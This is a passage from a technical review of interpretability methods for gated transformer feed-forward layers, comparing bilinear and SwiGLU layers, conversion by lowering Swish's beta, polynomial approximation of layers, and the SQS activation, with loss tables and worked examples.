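The unfiltered list of neurons in one of Arora and colleagues' agreement circuits also includes neurons with no single meaning. For one neuron in layer 19, the description of positive activations mentions production processes in the chemical industry, and the description of negative activations mentions French verb forms such as "pourrait". Another neuron responds positively to the English pronoun "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns. Each side of these neurons may be fairly clear by itself, but separating the signs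 does not always help, because many of the descriptions for one sign are lists of loosely related words.

A small circuit is therefore compatible with polysemantic neurons. The circuit test measures how few units a behaviour needs, and a neuron can contribute strongly to verb agreement while also serving unrelated functions on other texts. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations are more uniform than its wider range of activations, which supports the same conclusion.

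Making neurons more interpretable seems to require more than a gate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) forced most of a model's weights to zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The resulting circuits often contained neurons that corresponded to natural concepts, but making the weights sparser reduced the model's capability.

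### Whether the gate is responsible

None of these studies isolates the effect of the activation function. Arora and colleagues compare 14,336 hidden units per layer with 4,096 output coordinates in the same model, so the two sets also differ in size. Even if privilege explains the result, as they suggest, the result doesn't favour SwiGLU over a bilinear layer, because a bilinear layer's hidden units are privileged too. They also speculate that gated layers may let a model hold more features without making its activations less sparse, but they don't test this.

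Gerstner and Schütze compare models with and without gates. In their gated models, neurons that weaken what they read appear mostly in late layers, whereas earlier work on GPT-2 found them mostly in early ones. They take this as a sign that gated models work quite differently inside. But GPT-2 also differs from the newer models in its training data and other parts of its architecture, and it has no second factor, so the comparison can't separate the effect of multiplying two readings from the effect of applying Swish to one of them.

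Pearce and colleagues trained SwiGLU and bilinear models on TinyStories. Comparing circuits in the two could show whether the product alone is enough to make hidden units useful. It would be enough if the bilinear model needed no more neurons than the SwiGLU model for the same behaviour. If the bilinear model needed many more, critics of bilinear layers would have evidence for learned alignment, which their argument currently lacks.

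## Replacing or approximating the gate so that weights can be read

A SwiGLU layer has no exact table of coefficients because of its activation function. Researchers have tried training without this function, removing it from a trained model, replacing it with one that keeps the layer closer to bilinear, and keeping it but approximating the layer with a polynomial.

### Training with bilinear layers

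Shazeer's 2020 comparison gives an early estimate of how much worse a transformer performs with bilinear layers than with SwiGLU. On held-out text, the ordinary ReLU model had a loss of 1.677, the bilinear model 1.648 and the SwiGLU model 1.636, so the bilinear layer kept about 70% of SwiGLU's advantage over ReLU. Shazeer trained each model to the end only once, but he also ran four shorter training runs of each kind, in which the bilinear models averaged 1.960 and the SwiGLU models 1.944. The standard deviations were 0.005 and 0.010, so the difference is probably real. After fine-tuning, SwiGLU scored higher on two collections of language-understanding tests, but the bilinear model gave more exactly correct answers than any other variant on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

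Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, retested many proposed changes to the transformer, including the bilinear layer (which they called LiGLU), in a 223-million-parameter model. Most of the changes didn't help. Among the activation functions, they singled out SwiGLU and GeGLU for improving results without slowing the model down. Shazeer was a co-author and had used the same codebase, so the retest was not fully independent.

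In their TinyStories comparison of models with about 30 million parameters, Pearce and colleagues also accounted for training time and included ReGLU, which applies ReLU to the gate.

| Loss on TinyStories | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Equal training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes through the data to match the bilinear model, but each pass took longer, so the advantage almost disappeared at equal training time. Pearce and colleagues caution that more efficient code could change this. Single-layer timings in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) suggest that the time saved by leaving out Swish also shrinks as layers grow. Leaving it out cut the time for a forward and backward pass by 11% with 512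 inputs, 512 outputs and a batch of 512, but by less than 2% with 2,048 of each. If large models behave like the larger layer, the time saved won't make up for the bilinear model's extra passes through the data.

The largest direct comparison is informal. A researcher trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb, combining bilinear or SwiGLU feed-forward layers with ordinary or bilinear attention, and recorded how much training each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice of feed-forward layer made almost no difference. The models with bilinear attention, which multiplies two attention patterns instead of using a softmax, needed slightly more training, and the fully bilinear model needed about 4% more batches than the standard one. Nearly all of that increase came from the attention, which can stay unchanged if the goal is only to read feed-forward weights.

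The 4% figure is uncertain in both directions. Bilinear attention needs two sets of queries and keys, so the models using it had about 10% more parameters. Softmax attention ran faster because optimised code exists for it, but the researcher treated training steps as equally long in all four models. In earlier runs at the size of the smallest GPT-2, the bilinear variants did much worse, possibly because the settings had been tuned for the standard model at that size. The researcher guesses that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention.

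Bilinear attention could take less compute on long texts. The score for a pair of tokens is (q₁·k₁)(q₂·k₂), where q₁ and q₂ are two query vectors of one token and k₁ and k₂ are two key vectors of the other, all of length d. This equals the dot product of two vectors of length d², one containing every product of a coordinate of q₁ with a coordinate of q₂, and the other containing the corresponding products for k₁ and k₂. Without a softmax, the model can add up the contributions of earlier tokens once instead of comparing every pair of tokens. For n tokens, compute then grows as n·d³ instead of n²·d, which is lower once n exceeds d², or 16,384 tokens for d = 128. However, the attention pattern becomes less flexible, because its rank cannot exceed d².

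There seems to be no published comparison of bilinear and SwiGLU layers in a model larger than these, and the larger gpt-oss model has more than 200 times as many parameters. In *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), which compared SwiGLU with a gate called MemGLU, the better gate depended on the model's size. MemGLU's loss was 0.11% lower on average with 9 million parameters and 0.12% higher with 30 million, and at each size the same gate was better for all three random seeds. *Training nGPT* (2026) reports that SwiGLU's lead over squared ReLU, an activation for ordinary layers, widened as the models grew towards 30 billion parameters, reaching 1% of the training loss. A near tie at 500 million parameters is therefore weak evidence about models a hundred times larger. The squared ReLU result doesn't predict that bilinear layers will fall behind, because squared ReLU doesn't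 multiply two different readings as a bilinear layer does.

### Fine-tuning the activation function away

A trained SwiGLU model can be converted to a bilinear one, without training from scratch, by lowering β in Swish_β(z) = z · sigmoid(βz) from 1 to 0. As β falls, the sigmoid flattens until it equals ½ everywhere. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) notes that Swish₀(z) is z/2, so the layer becomes a bilinear layer multiplied by ½, and doubling P removes that factor. The table gives the value of the unit from the first section, where w·x = 3 and v·x = 2, for x and −x as β falls with the weights fixed.

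| β | Unit at (2, 1) | Unit at (−2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 4.39 | 1.61 |
| 0.25 | 3.73 | 2.27 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 |

The two values always add up to 6, but the difference between them disappears. The unit can no longer keep its output near zero when the gate reading is negative, and further training has to compensate for that elsewhere.

The method also applies to GELU gates. Swish with β at about 1.7 approximates GELU, so the schedule can start at that value instead of at 1. A gpt-oss model uses almost this Swish gate but also limits the two readings, so one would have to remove those limits as well.

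Pearce and colleagues first tried the conversion in their workshop paper, using TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model trained on 3 trillion tokens. They set β to 0 immediately in one run and lowered it steadily over about 105 million tokens of FineWeb in another. Both runs ended at the same loss.

| Version of TinyLlama | Validation loss on FineWeb |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.559 |
| Bilinear, after 105 million tokens | 2.450 |
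| Bilinear, after 500 million tokens | 2.354 |
| SwiGLU, after 105 million tokens of fine-tuning | 2.294 |

The converted bilinear model has a lower loss than the original, but only because the original had not been trained on FineWeb. The fair comparison is with the fine-tuned SwiGLU model. The bilinear model's loss was 0.156 higher than that model's after 105 million tokens, and the gap fell to 0.060 once the bilinear model had seen 500 million. The bilinear model was still improving at that point, while the SwiGLU model had levelled off after 105 million.

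In their later paper, Pearce and colleagues trained both models on the same 400 million tokens. In the converted model, they lowered β linearly to 0 over the first 120 million tokens and then kept it there. This model finished with a loss about 0.05 higher than the SwiGLU model, so the probability it gave the correct next token was about 5% lower on average (as a geometric mean). The gap is larger than the differences of 0.012 and 0.016 between models trained from scratch, though those come from other datasets and much smaller models. But the conversion used only about 0.013% as many tokens as the original training and ran on a single graphics card. They tried only one schedule in this experiment and expect longer training to narrow the gap.

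### Whether the converted model still explains the original

The converted layers are exactly quadratic, so their weights can be analysed like those of any bilinear layer. The results may not apply to the original TinyLlama, because two models can have nearly the same loss and still compute their predictions differently. Pearce and colleagues warn that the conversion may alter a model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably, and they recommend using and studying the bilinear model itself.

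Lowering β slowly might help a model keep its mechanisms, because each small change leaves most of them working. Setting β to 0 at once disrupts every layer, and training then has to repair the damage. The two training runs took these two approaches and reached the same loss, so we cannot tell from the loss whether a mechanism survived or the model learned a replacement.

Researchers could test directly whether a circuit survives conversion. Conversion doesn't reorder the hidden units, so every unit in the converted model has a counterpart in the original. If researchers found neurons in TinyLlama whose activations control an answer, as Arora and colleagues did in Llama 3.1, and changing them had the same effects after conversion, that would be some evidence that the circuit had survived. They could also use the converted weights to predict the effect of an intervention, then try it on the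 original. Pearce and colleagues report only losses for TinyLlama, so for now an analysis of the converted model can at most suggest hypotheses about the original.

### Fitting a polynomial to the existing layer

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, leave the network unchanged and look for the polynomial that best approximates it. The best polynomial depends on the distribution of inputs, because a quadratic that fits well near zero may fit badly further away. They assume Gaussian inputs with a given mean and covariance. Of all distributions with that mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so assuming it adds as little further information about the data as possible.

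If f is the layer and g the polynomial, the method minimises the average squared error E‖f(x) − g(x)‖². For a linear g with coefficient matrix B, this is ordinary least squares, with the solution

B = Cov[x]⁻¹ Cov[x, f(x)].

Usually one would estimate the second covariance by running the layer on many inputs, but Gaussian inputs make this unnecessary. Any reading y = w·x is then Gaussian too, and a result called Stein's lemma gives

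Cov(xⱼ, φ(y)) = Cov(xⱼ, y) · E[φ′(y)]

for an activation function φ with derivative φ′. The right-hand side needs only the weights, the covariance of the inputs and the average of a function of one variable. For a quadratic g, Belrose and Rigg treat every product xᵢxⱼ as an additional input, and they prove a theorem that reduces the averages to one variable again. The same theorem covers gated layers.

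A single SwiGLU unit gives an idea of the accuracy to expect. Suppose its value reading u and gate reading z are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The best quadratic approximation to u · Swish(z) is then

½uz + 0.21u,

where 0.21 is the average of Swish(z). This approximation accounts for about 82% of the variance in the unit's output. If the standard deviation of the gate readings is halved, the figure rises to about 91%, because Swish is closer to a straight line over a narrower range.

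The approximation is a bilinear unit plus a linear term, even if the two readings are correlated or have nonzero means. If both means are zero, a correlation changes only the linear term. Otherwise, the best fit can also contain a multiple of z², but uz and z² share the factor z, so the quadratic part is still a single product. For Gaussian inputs, the method therefore turns a SwiGLU layer into a bilinear layer with the same number of hidden units, plus a linear layer. One can then compute the eigenvectors for any output direction as usual.

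Belrose and Rigg derived the formulas for gated layers but ran their experiments on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. At the end of training, the quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs on artificial inputs drawn from a mixture of Gaussians, one for each digit. People find these inputs hard to distinguish from real MNIST images. Between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, the error of the best linear fit rose sharply while that of the quadratic fit hardly changed, so the network was mostly learning quadratic structure.

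Belrose and Rigg computed the quadratic fit in this experiment by gradient descent rather than in closed form. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and therefore 307,720 distinct products of two pixels. Solving for their coefficients exactly would require a covariance matrix with about 95 billion entries, too large for the graphics card's memory. They instead started from the exact solution for a standard normal distribution, where this matrix is diagonal, and improved it using samples from the mixture. A single Gaussian with any other covariance would avoid this problem because a linear change of coordinates turns it into a standard normal distribution and leaves the layer's readings linear.

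They also tested whether analyzing the approximation reveals anything about the original network. From the linear fit they computed the ten input directions that matter most for the ten digits, then removed these directions from every image. Removing four of them pushed the ReLU network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten brought it close to chance, although people could still read the digits. The original and its approximations lost accuracy at nearly the same rate. The analysis of the simpler model therefore correctly predicted how the original would fail, and this kind of evidence is missing for the converted TinyLlama.

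It isn't known whether the method would work as well in a language model. A Gaussian fails to capture much of the structure of the residual stream, where a few coordinates can take extreme values and each feature is usually absent. Belrose and Rigg propose transformers as future work, and they acknowledge that their approach alone can do little if the best quadratic fit is poor.

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) offers some encouraging but indirect evidence. It reports that a model can send the most nearly linear computations of its feed-forward layers through a linear path that uses less compute, with almost no loss. The paper explains this in two ways. GELU is close to linear over most of its input range, and a feed-forward layer may add so little to the residual stream that even a highly nonlinear layer has a small effect. Only the first explanation would help an interpreter, because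 when a layer has little effect, replacing it does little harm even if the replacement describes it badly.

### Freezing the gate at one input

A SwiGLU layer can be described exactly if the description only has to hold for a single input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) runs the model once and then treats the output of the Swish function as a constant, which makes the layer linear in its input. In the earlier example, the gate gives 1.76 at (2, 1), so the frozen unit computes 1.76 · (w·x) and gives the correct value of 5.28. At (−2, −1), the same formula gives −5.28 instead of 0.72. According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, TensorLens similarly represents an entire transformer as one linear operator that changes with every input. Such methods can explain why a model gave a particular answer, but they don't describe the weights in a way that holds for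 all inputs.

### A gate that keeps the symmetry

Abohwo and Mosen designed an activation function that is meant to match the performance of SwiGLU while keeping the eigenvectors of a bilinear layer meaningful. They call it Signed Quadratic Shrink (SQS). In the version they used, it is

SQS(z) = (z − c · sgn(z)) / (1 + λ|z|), with c = 0.01 and λ = 0.5,

where sgn(z) is 1 if z is zero or positive and −1 if z is negative. They started from the fact that a bilinear layer's output is a weighted sum of squares. Squares have very small gradients near zero and very large ones far from zero, which can make training difficult. The denominator addresses the second problem by slowing the growth for large readings.

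| Gate reading z | Bilinear | SQS | Swish |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4 | −1.33 | −0.07 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.66 | −0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.33 | 3.93 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.67 | 10.00 |

Like the bilinear gate, SQS changes sign with z, so a unit still gives the same value for x and −x. But SQS, unlike the bilinear gate, never exceeds 2 in magnitude, so an SQS unit grows roughly quadratically for small inputs and only linearly for large ones.

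On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, SQS clearly beat the bilinear layer on loss but not SwiGLU.

| Final loss | Bilinear | SQS | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.143 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.361 |
| TinyStories | 1.9065 | 1.9020 | 1.9042 |

The paper's text says that SQS reached the lowest final loss on MNIST, which contradicts these numbers. The three layers also had nearly identical accuracy on MNIST, about 97.8%. The TinyStories model had four layers with 128-dimensional vectors. All the activation functions tested in it finished within 0.005 of each other, which is too close to rank them from what seems to be one run each.

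To see what SQS preserves, Abohwo and Mosen trained one-layer image classifiers and computed eigenvectors by the same procedure as for a bilinear layer. The leading eigenvectors looked like digits and clothes, and a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. The most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of bilinear models, and none had a similarity below 0.5.

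The procedure uses only W, V and P, so it leaves out the activation function. Adding up the eigenvectors' contributions therefore gives the output of a bilinear layer with the same weights, not the output of the SQS layer. At a gate reading of 4, the bilinear unit is three times as large as the SQS unit, but at 0.1 it is only about 1.2 times as large, so rescaling can't remove the error. The eigenvectors may still point to the right patterns, but Abohwo and Mosen don't measure how well the eigenvectors predict the layer's output. They also don't report eigenvectors computed in the same way from a SwiGLU layer. If those resembled the bilinear ones as closely as the SQS eigenvectors do, there would be little reason to change the gate.

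### Costs compared

| Approach | Exactness | Data needed for the analysis | Largest model tested | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train with bilinear layers | Exact | None for the coefficients | About 500 million parameters | Loss higher by 0.012 to 0.016 in small models, almost no difference in the largest |
| Lower β to 0 | Exact for the converted model, untested for the original | 400 million tokens for the conversion | 1.1 billion parameters | Loss higher by about 0.05 |
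| Fit a polynomial | Over 95% of variance in one small ReLU network | Mean and covariance of the inputs | One-hidden-layer digit classifier | None, since the model stays the same |
| Use SQS | Unmeasured, since the analysis omits the gate | None for the eigenvectors | One-layer image classifiers for the eigenvectors, a small four-layer language model for the loss | None apparent in the language model |

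The first two approaches give up some performance for an exact description, and they have been tried on language models. Only the polynomial fit describes an already released model without altering it, but nobody seems to have published a test of it on the SwiGLU layers of a language model. Such a test would take fairly little compute. For each layer, one could estimate the mean and covariance of the inputs from ordinary text, compute the best quadratic fit, and measure how much of the layer's output it explains on other text.

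The fit could also improve the conversion of existing models. Setting β to 0 keeps the old weights and discards the linear term that the best quadratic approximation would include. Starting from the fitted layers instead would keep the converted model closer to the original, at least on Gaussian inputs. The model might then need less further training, so its circuits might change less.
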